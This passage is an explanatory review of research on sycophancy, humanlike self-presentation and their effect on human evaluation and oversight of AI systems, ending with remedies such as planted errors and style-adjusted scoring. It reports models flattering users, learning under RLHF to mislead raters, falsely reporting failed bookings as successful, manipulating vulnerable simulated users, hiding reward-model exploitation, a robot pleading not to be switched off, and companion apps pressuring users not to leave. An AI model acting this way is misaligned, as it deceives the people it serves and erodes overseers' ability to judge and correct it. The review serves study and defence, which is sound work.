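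In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher. They also trusted the sycophantic AI 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. It made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the non-sycophantic one, so many of them may not have realised they were rewarding agreement.

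In the live conversations, however, the researchers instructed the alternative chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People rated either a chatbot that agreed with them or one that condemned them, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in ratings was a reward for agreeing and how much was a penalty for condemning. A balanced chatbot might have scored as well as the one that agreed.

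Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. To measure accuracy under pressure, they asked all four factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four. The table shows how much higher participants rated each of the others than the objective version, on five-point scales.

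| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, above objective | Satisfaction, above objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The most accurate version got the lowest ratings, but ratings did not keep rising as accuracy fell. The strongly sycophantic version gave almost no correct answers, yet its approval was not significantly higher than the ordinary version's. This may be because the ordinary version was already agreeable. On one benchmark, it matched the user's stated opinion 71.7 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected of an even-handed chatbot.

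The results don't show that people prefer false answers, because the policy questions had no correct answers. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone and agreement together. They had told the objective version to be respectful, but it scored only 3.66 for respect, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

Approval was also a poor guide to usefulness. In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails each and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader found no significant difference between versions in the quality of the final emails.

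### Separating praise from agreement

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o. The chatbot either complimented them or kept a neutral tone and, independently, either adopted their opinion or continued to present both sides. The table shows participants' ratings of its authenticity on a seven-point scale.

| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
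|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also complimented them and more authentic when its tone was neutral. This interaction was small, explaining about 2 percent of the variation (p = 0.033). Sun and Wang conclude that the effect carried over to trust, but their evidence for that step is only a correlation.

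It is also unclear how much participants noticed the difference in tone. On average, they rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang call this difference statistically significant, but the standard errors they give, 0.11 for each average, are too large for a difference of 0.16 to be significant.

The experiment with imagined disputes supports the same idea. Cheng and colleagues wrote each AI opinion in both a machinelike style and the tone of a close friend. Their published coefficients imply that siding with the reader raised trust in the AI's morality by 0.61 points when the style was machinelike, but had almost no effect when it was friendly (0.61 − 0.63 = −0.02). The effect on willingness to use the AI again was 0.83 points with the machinelike style and 0.26 with the friendly one.

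Both studies suggest that people trust agreement more when it doesn't sound like flattery. If that is right, a developer who removed a chatbot's compliments without reducing its tendency to agree could make its sycophancy more persuasive. The evidence is thin because both interaction effects were small and the experiments measured different things.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the version Meta released to the public lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled replies. AiNews reports that when LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

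Meta had entered a different model, called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it described as optimised for chat. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the name included "Experimental". But Meta had not pointed out that the result did not apply to the model people could download.

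The Decoder (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. Arena's analysis of tone found that Meta's experimental model ranked lower once Arena adjusted for formatting, length, emojis and sentiment, so the model's style probably accounted for some of its success. The gap between the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of style, because Meta's tuning may also have changed the content of the answers.

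LMArena responded by updating its policies for entries. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without an adjustment for style, so readers can see which chatbots' rankings depend on style. The adjustment can correct only for features that someone has chosen to measure. Arena also records changes to its methods in a public *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

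Also in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it had made the chatbot "overly flattering or agreeable". According to Sun and Wang, the company acknowledged that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction had led to supportive but insincere responses. Training a reward model on ratings from people who favoured agreement would produce the same result. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but a diagnosis made after a release is weaker evidence than a comparison of two models, one trained with the suspect feedback and one without it.

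Withdrawing the update did not remove the tendency toward sycophancy, which was already present in earlier versions. The sycophantic opinions that Cheng and colleagues showed to people in the imagined disputes came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update. They also tested 11 models from several companies on 2,000 disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the person telling the story. On average, the models responded that this person was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

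Sycophancy was still a problem in 2026. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, pairs of accounts that described the same dispute from opposite sides. Without special instructions, it told both people they were not at fault in 24.6 percent of the pairs. Telling it to be objective reduced this only to 19.4 percent, although the instruction greatly improved its accuracy under pressure. The tests differ too much to show whether OpenAI's models have become less sycophantic since the withdrawal.

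## Could a system come to present itself in ways that win better evaluations?

OpenAI attributed the flattery in its withdrawn GPT-4o update to optimising for users' short-term satisfaction. If that is right, training made the chatbot flatter users without any designer choosing that. A system can acquire an appealing presentation in at least four ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

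| Route | How the presentation comes about | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A developer chooses it | Conclusive, since developers say so |
| Selection | Training or testing favours outputs that people rate highly, whatever earned the rating | Strong in theory and simulation, disputed for real raters |
| Adaptation | A model changes its manner to suit the person during a conversation | Good evidence that it happens, but only simulations show it exploiting people for ratings |
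| Strategy | A model picks its manner because of the effect it predicts on its evaluator | A few hints, and one model that researchers built to behave in a similar way |

The routes can combine. Training a chatbot on users' ratings might select for a model that adapts to each user.

### Choosing a warmer manner

Developers openly design for appeal. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, cite OpenAI's stated aim to make its models "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic's stated aim for its models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users. But developers may not be able to make a chatbot warmer without changing anything else.

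Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, to answer in that style. The warm models had higher error rates than the originals on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 given in the paper's abstract.

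The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

Three of the models were also trained in the same way on replies rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so the training process itself probably didn't cause the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and maths, except for the smallest model on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the increase in errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

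Some of the extra agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers' definition of warmth included "validating language" and the models were trained on it. That doesn't explain why the models also got more trivia questions wrong. GPT-4o may have introduced some errors when it rewrote the training replies, since the researchers checked only 50 of them against the originals. But the cold replies were rewritten in a similar way, and training on them didn't cause the same harm.

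### How selection favours presentation

Selection requires no interest in presentation from anyone. Suppose a developer generates 16 answers to the same question and keeps the one that raters score highest. Each answer's score is

score = quality + presentation bonus

Quality has a standard deviation of 1 across the answers. The bonus, which might come from a cheerful tone, is independent of quality and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both follow a bell curve.

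The standard deviation of the scores is then √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 1.97 points above average. Quality accounts for 80 percent of the variance in scores (1/1.25), and so for 80 percent of the winner's lead.

The developer therefore gains about 1.58 points of quality. With a perfect judge, who ignored the bonus, the gain would have been 1.77. The raters see an improvement of 1.97, a quarter more than the real one. The extra 0.39 points come from presentation, which rises by about 0.8 of its own standard deviation, so the chosen answers are noticeably more cheerful even though nobody asked for that.

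Presentation matters more when the answers differ little in quality. If the standard deviation of quality were only 0.25, the proportions would reverse, and presentation would account for 80 percent of the winner's lead. This could happen with everyday questions that a capable model nearly always answers well.

In this example, choosing from more answers always improves quality, even if it improves presentation too, but real selection can do worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which a standard reward model's scores diverged from a separate "gold" measure of quality as selection pushed the chosen answers further from typical ones. A redesigned reward model's scores stayed consistent with the gold measure. Many features of an answer can inflate a reward model's scores, so the result doesn't show that presentation caused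 the divergence.

### What chatbots do by default

If selection or design has made chatbots more personable, we should see this in products that nobody has instructed to act human. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for 14 humanlike behaviours in the 2024 models Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The behaviours fell into four groups: presenting oneself as a person, claiming a body, expressing inner states, and building a relationship through empathy or validation.

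Another AI model played the user in 960 five-exchange conversations with each chatbot. Software counted first-person pronouns. Three AI judges checked every reply for the other 13 behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two found it.

The four chatbots behaved much alike. Relationship-building was their most frequent humanlike behaviour, followed by the use of first-person pronouns. Only first-person pronouns and validation of the user appeared in more than half of each chatbot's replies. Humanlike behaviour was most common when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching, and less common when the user wanted career advice or help with planning. The opening questions encouraged this behaviour, for instance by asking what the chatbot had most enjoyed as a child, so the figures don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

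For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first exchange. That may sound as if chatbots become more humanlike as they talk, but a constant rate would produce the same pattern. If a behaviour has probability p in every reply, the share of its first appearances that come in replies two to five is

1 − p / [1 − (1 − p)⁵]

When p is 0.1, this is 76 percent. The finding is a good reason to test chatbots in longer conversations, but it isn't evidence that their manner changes. Humanlike replies also tended to follow one another, possibly because some topics invite several in a row.

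To check that people notice these behaviours, Ibrahim and colleagues instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro to show either many of them or few, then had 1,101 participants each talk with one version for 10 to 20 minutes. On average, participants rated the chatbot's humanlikeness 4 out of 5 when it showed many of the behaviours and 3.25 when it showed few. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had talked with the more humanlike version would give the higher rating about 71 percent of the time. The experiment didn't measure whether people also judged the chatbot's answers to be better. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, making a chatbot seem more humanlike did not make it seem more competent.

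The researchers suspect the chatbots are similar because their developers train them in similar ways, discouraging talk of a family or childhood while encouraging friendliness. That is plausible, but the researchers tested only finished products. Comparing the same model before and after training on human ratings would show how much of its manner came from the ratings.

### Does training on approval make errors more convincing?

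The best-known evidence that systems come to present themselves in ways that win better evaluations is a 2024 experiment whose design later researchers have challenged. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training on human ratings. They trained one small model to answer questions about a long passage and argue for its answer, and another to write programs. The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human approval, including a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena.

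Experienced readers and computing students then judged the results, with three minutes for each question or ten for each program. The table shows how many wrong answers they accepted.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

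After training, overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers became barely more accurate. The question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the kind of simple test the students tended to write.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training largely explain these results. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training, which left about 87 percent of the questions unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

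Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with Arena votes, using full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the passages short again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human judgments. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

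According to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online post about the critique, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic. The critics have the better case, because nobody would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer. The human results still apply to the models that people judged, and those people could see the passage. The results show what can happen when a model is rewarded for persuasive answers that neither it nor its reward model can check, but they are poor evidence about training in which checking is possible.

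Raters often see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* summarises a mathematical proof that, under such conditions, deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail. Suppose an assistant fails at 20 percent of the bookings it attempts, and raters approve of every booking that appears to have worked. An assistant that admits its failures gets 80 percent approval, while one that always reports success gets 100 percent until someone discovers the failed bookings.

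### Adapting to the person

People often want a system to adjust its manner. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* includes the ability to change self-presentation to fit the situation in its taxonomy of robots' social skills. A hotel robot might be polite with an elderly guest and funny with a child. The difference between friendship and planning conversations suggests that language models already do something similar.

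Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a model could adapt to users in ways that raise its ratings at their expense. They repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

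In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had worked, or to discourage the user from taking the trip by mentioning the weather at the destination.

These results show that selection can produce a model that treats people differently according to how they are likely to rate it, but not how often this would happen with real users. The researchers wrote gullibility or dependence into the vulnerable users' backgrounds, which made them easier to recognise than most real people would be. The model changed its advice as well as its manner, so the experiment doesn't test presentation alone. But if the same thing happened in a real product, testers could easily miss it. A sample of 50 users would contain none of the vulnerable 2 percent about 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

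### Is there evidence of strategy?

A model can present itself in a way that wins better evaluations without predicting anyone's reaction, just as a flower attracts bees without predicting their behavior. Its presentation is strategic only if the model chooses it because of the effect it expects on whoever is judging it.

Williams and colleagues came closest to observing this. They had their trained models reason before answering in a scratchpad described as hidden. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation of the user, but far more of it looked like motivated reasoning, in which the model justified the answer that training had rewarded. Even the passages consistent with manipulation are weak evidence of it, because a model's written reasoning may not determine its answer.

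Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also released a model that behaves in a similar way, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. It exploits known biases in reward models while concealing that it does so, and it was made so that others could practise detecting hidden objectives. It shows that a language model can behave this way, but its makers deliberately trained it to, and it exploits the biases of reward models.

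None of these studies clearly shows a model arriving at the strategy by itself. A better test would give a model the same task several times, each time describing a reader who likes either warmth or terse answers. The reader would score the work in some runs and only read it in others. A model that matched the reader's taste in both cases would be adapting to its audience, while one that did so only when the reader controlled its score would be responding to the evaluation.

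### Appeals against being switched off

A machine's appeal can change what people do even if the machine has no strategy. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with the robot NAO. With some participants, NAO joked and described its supposed tastes and experiences, while with the others it kept to the task.

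A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. NAO responded to 43 of them with "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Thirteen of these 43 people left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection, a difference of 28 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 13 to 42).

NAO's earlier friendliness made no significant difference to whether people switched it off. Among those who did switch off the objecting robot, people who had met the businesslike version hesitated for an average of 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had met the friendly one. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and suggest that an emotional plea clashed with the robot's earlier businesslike manner. Times in the businesslike group varied so much (a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds) that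 a few very slow people could account for much of the gap.

Some participants said they left the robot on because they felt sorry for it or because it did not want to be switched off. Others said they were curious or afraid of doing something wrong. The participants had just heard that the experiment's data was still being saved, so the plea may have sounded partly like a technical warning. A comparison with a robot that said in a neutral voice that it should stay on would have shown how much the expression of fear added.

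Participants also had no particular reason to switch NAO off. People can be much less hesitant when they are instructed to act. In earlier experiments that Horstmann and colleagues describe, every participant obeyed an order to smash a small robot with a hammer, and every participant gave a robot what they believed was the strongest electric shock, though many showed compassion for it.

### Appeals against leaving

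Commercial companion chatbots make similar appeals. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes a test in which software held short conversations with six popular apps and then said goodbye, 200 times to each. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure in 37 percent of cases on average, from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

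The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep talking. The table shows what they did next, on average.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |
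| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger led people to send more messages after all five appeals, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued. About 43 percent of these people responded politely, even though the chatbot was making it awkward to leave, and 75 percent repeated that they wanted to go.

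The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of emotion, because a friendly goodbye ends a conversation, whereas most of the other replies call for an answer. The hint had by far the largest effect and was among the least emotional replies. A practical question, such as whether the user wanted a summary, might have kept people almost as long.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges or, for comparison, a plainer goodbye, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after the plainer goodbye, 70 after the claim to exist solely for the user and 74 after the pretended grab. It was 43 after the hint, even though people recognised the hint as more manipulative than the plainer goodbye.

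The appeal that kept people talking longest was therefore one they did not penalise. A company that tried several farewells and kept whichever led to the longest sessions would end up using the hint, even if nobody there meant to manipulate anyone. De Freitas and colleagues emphasise that most of these companies profit when people stay longer, but we can't tell from the apps' replies alone whether a designer's instructions, training on engagement or the way characters talk in fiction produced them.

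### When self-presentation is honest

People are sometimes right to respond well to how a system presents itself. A robot that asks its user to wait because it is saving a file has given a good reason, and encouragement from a tutor can keep a student working. The taxonomy in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* includes, among the communication skills a robot might need, "impression management tactics", meaning signals that a robot gives about its own characteristics.

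One way to tell whether presentation is useful is to ask whether it makes people's judgments more accurate or only more favourable. Suppose one answer deserves a rating of 6 out of 7 and another deserves 3. The table gives invented ratings for three ways of presenting both answers.

| Presentation | Answer worth 6 | Answer worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Confident when right, hesitant when wrong | 5.8 | 3.2 |
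| Equally friendly for both | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Confidence that matches quality leaves the average rating at 4.5 but brings both ratings closer to the answers' actual quality. Friendliness raises the average to 5.0 but does not change the gap between the ratings, so raters are no better at telling the answers apart. Users may still want a friendly chatbot for its own sake, so developers can ask separately how pleasant an answer was and whether it was correct. Friendliness then fails the test only if it raises the ratings for correctness.

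The same test can be applied to appeals. If a robot objects to 10 of 100 attempts to switch it off, and nine of those 10 would have lost someone's work, its objection is worth hearing. If it objects every time, its objections give no information about whether work would be lost. NAO's plea would fail the test because it was scripted and had nothing to do with the robot's condition. A chatbot that says "before you go" passes only if it has something to add, such as a reminder that the user has forgotten to submit a form.

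A system that keeps learning from ratings needs to pass the test repeatedly, because honest signals can be unpopular. If raters mark down answers that include "I'm not certain", training will tend to remove the phrase even where it is accurate. Developers could detect this by tracking how often a model expresses doubt about answers that turn out to be wrong. If that figure falls between rounds of training while the error rate stays the same, the model is learning from the ratings to hide its uncertainty.

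## How much does this weaken human oversight, and what reduces the effect?

No published experiment appears to have measured how much a humanlike presentation weakens oversight at work. Such an experiment would need to have trained people supervise either a plain or a humanlike version of a real system for weeks, then count the errors each group missed. Most studies have recorded the opinions of laypeople after a single session. Even so, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls humanlike language the most fundamental model characteristic that can lead people to rely too much on language models. A few recent experiments come closer to testing that claim because they measured whether people checked a chatbot's answers or could tell right answers from wrong ones.

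### Warm wording and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran the most direct test in *The Decision to Verify*. They asked 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten to open with "Amazing question!" and include emojis and emotional words. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

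Warmth made no significant difference to whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking seemed to be mostly habit, since 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never did. But when the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm (p = 0.030). The odds roughly doubled, which would raise an even chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 67 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from almost no effect to nearly four times the odds.

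Warmth increased the odds of accepting correct answers (p = 0.057) by almost as much as it increased the odds of accepting wrong ones, the result Yazan and colleagues emphasise. The similar increases suggest that warmth made people more willing to accept answers in general, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warmth also had no significant effect on how often people answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong. People who rejected its answer still had to choose from three other options, only one of which was correct.

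The size of the effect is also uncertain because the analysis adjusted for people's trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. People gave both opinions after seeing the chatbot's answers, so if warmth changed those opinions, the adjustment could have distorted the estimate. The "neutral" chatbot also scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.66 for the warm one, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a friendlier one.

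### Telling true from false in a conversation

A conversational format may reduce sensitivity as well. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people two true and two false health texts. Each person saw all four in one format, either as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts. The table gives average credibility ratings out of 5, with differences calculated before rounding.

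| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The chatbot format raised ratings of only the false texts, nearly halving the gap between true and false, so it didn't simply make people more generous. The forum did even worse, so the problem isn't specific to AI. The formats also differed in more than conversation, since the article had a photograph and the forum showed a username that suggested medical expertise. The result depends on two false claims, one promoting urine therapy and the other denying that most people with high blood pressure need medication.

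*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports two experiments that measured the same ability in a total of 1,222 people. In both experiments, people did worse with a voice assistant than with static text. In one experiment but not the other, they also did worse with a chatbot that typed out its answers. The evidence that voices weaken this ability is therefore stronger than the evidence that typed conversation does.

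Making an AI's voice sound more human doesn't seem to add much to its influence on people's judgments. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed symptoms with help from an AI that spoke in either a humanlike or a machinelike voice. They rated the two voices differently on seven of eight qualities. The AI shifted people's confidence by about 1.0 scale points on average, and this effect differed between the voices by only 0.05 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.33 to 0.24). A humanlike voice could have changed the AI's effect on confidence by about a third at most. People also didn't change their diagnosis significantly more often with one voice than with the other.

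A physical machine's face can also distract people. Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021) tracked the eye movements of people working with an industrial robot and found that decorative eyes drew their gaze away from the task. Robot eyes can help when they show where the robot will move next. Similarly, in the experiment by Carter and colleagues, the simulated submarine's intonation helped when it marked the doubtful part of an answer.

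### How well skilled people catch errors

Programmers miss many errors even when nobody has made the system more humanlike. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a "silent" defect in the other two, where it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. For example, one program meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds.

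Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed.

Laziness does not fully explain these failures, because in 65 of the 71 cases people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases people produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. A likeable agent might make the problem worse if people accepted its assurances sooner, but Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the agent's manner.

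Reviewing finished work is only part of oversight. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance, planned with their agents and watched them work. The experiments on presentation provide little evidence about these stages. For example, people might give a personable agent wider permissions before it starts, and a test of error detection would not measure that.

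Professionals sometimes treat a chatbot's words as testimony. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Ball (2026) describes how major news outlets reported that xAI was taking action over sexualised images of children produced by its chatbot, Grok. xAI had announced no such thing, and the outlets' source was Grok's reply to a user who had asked it for a "heartfelt apology". In another case, lawyers suing Google cited Gemini's "confirmation" that its training data included a particular novel, which Ball argues the model could not know. The lawyers say their case doesn't rely on Gemini's answer.

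Ball attributes such mistakes to anthropomorphism. That is plausible, but Grok's post also looked like the company statement reporters were expecting. They might have repeated a fake press release just as readily.

### Changing who asks and what raters see

The easiest remedy is to have a separate form ask for the rating instead of the chatbot. This addresses users' politeness toward the chatbot, but the gain may be small, because the politeness effect has failed to replicate on desktop computers and nobody seems to have isolated it with language models. Fewer users may respond to a separate form. It also can't undo the effect of the conversation itself, so users persuaded by a warm answer will still be persuaded when they rate it.

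Hiding the source prevents reactions to a label, such as the lower ratings readers gave to stories they thought an AI had written, but it does little about reactions to how an answer is presented. In the second of the two credibility experiments, removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia for some participants changed neither the average ratings nor the effect of the format. Hiding the source can also remove information that people have good reason to want.

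Developers can go further and have software rewrite every output in one neutral style before anyone rates it. Yazan and colleagues did the reverse and had their warm chatbot rewrite neutral answers, which shows that it is practical to change the style while keeping the main claims fixed. It is less clear that raters would judge neutral rewrites more accurately. The software might correct a mistake, drop a caveat or add an error, and the ratings would then partly reflect those changes. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

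Rewriting responses in a neutral style doesn't work when the developer also wants to evaluate the AI's manner, as with a companion or a tutor. One group of raters could then judge the accuracy of the neutral version while another judges the manner of the original, which would roughly double the cost.

### Adjusting scores for style

Statistical adjustment corrects the scores afterwards without changing the outputs, as Arena does by adding a style term to its ranking model. It takes little work once the votes are collected, and it suits leaderboards, where only the totals matter, but it can't help a supervisor who has to approve or reject a single action.

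Adjusting scores for presentation can also remove too much. Suppose clear headings add 0.5 to an answer's score, and 0.2 of that reflects real usefulness. Subtracting the full 0.5 would underrate the answer by 0.2. To separate the two parts, developers would have to vary the headings at random and measure whether readers find or understand more.

Adjustment also does not restore lost sensitivity. If a friendly manner makes raters worse at telling good answers from bad, each vote contains less information about quality, and developers would need more votes or more careful raters.

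### Planting known errors

To find out whether a presentation makes evaluators lenient or less sensitive, developers can mix outputs containing known errors with outputs they know to be good. The signal detection formulas then work in reverse:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the evaluator wrongly faults. The function z is the inverse of Φ, so it turns a proportion back into a position on the bell curve. The table shows invented results for an evaluator who reviews two versions of the same agent.

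| Version | Planted errors caught, of 40 | Good outputs wrongly faulted, of 80 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Friendly | 24 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

This evaluator is more lenient with the friendly version but no less sensitive, so stricter instructions might solve the problem. If sensitivity (d′) had fallen, the evaluator would need more time, better tools or a plainer display.

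Planting errors takes a lot of reviewing, because a company would need about 150 of them for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 75 to 60 percent in the share of errors caught. It must also make sure that none of them reaches a customer. In the coding study, participants fixed one silent defect only 8 percent of the time and another 75 percent of the time, so a fair comparison has to use the same errors, or equally hard ones, in both versions.

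Known errors might also keep reviewers alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that pattern is real, one success is enough to make people relax. But the 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

### Checking the work itself

Where a correct answer exists, the best protection is to check the work directly, by running the code or finding the original document. Running a program shows whether it subtracts a refund, regardless of the agent's tone. Similarly, calling xAI's press office gives better evidence of the company's policy than an apology from Grok does.

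It is hard to choose a check that would fail if the code were wrong. The compulsory tests caught none of the silent defects, and one participant said they had assumed the code was correct because it passed. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the billing error, because the total should have been zero. If people ask the agent to check its own work, the system under review also chooses the test.

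Checking with a second AI may help. In the experiment on warm chatbots, people who consulted other AI sources more often tended to answer more accurately, while visits to ordinary web pages showed no such link. This is only a correlation, and a second model may repeat the first one's mistake, especially if both draw on the same misleading page.

How a system displays its work also affects how people check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long record of an agent's steps. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. A developer with a limited budget may gain more from improving how that record is displayed than from changing the agent's name or face.

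Checking an AI system's output directly takes time and expertise, and many tasks have no agreed correct answer. For example, no test can determine whether advice about a family argument was wise.

### Removing humanlike wording

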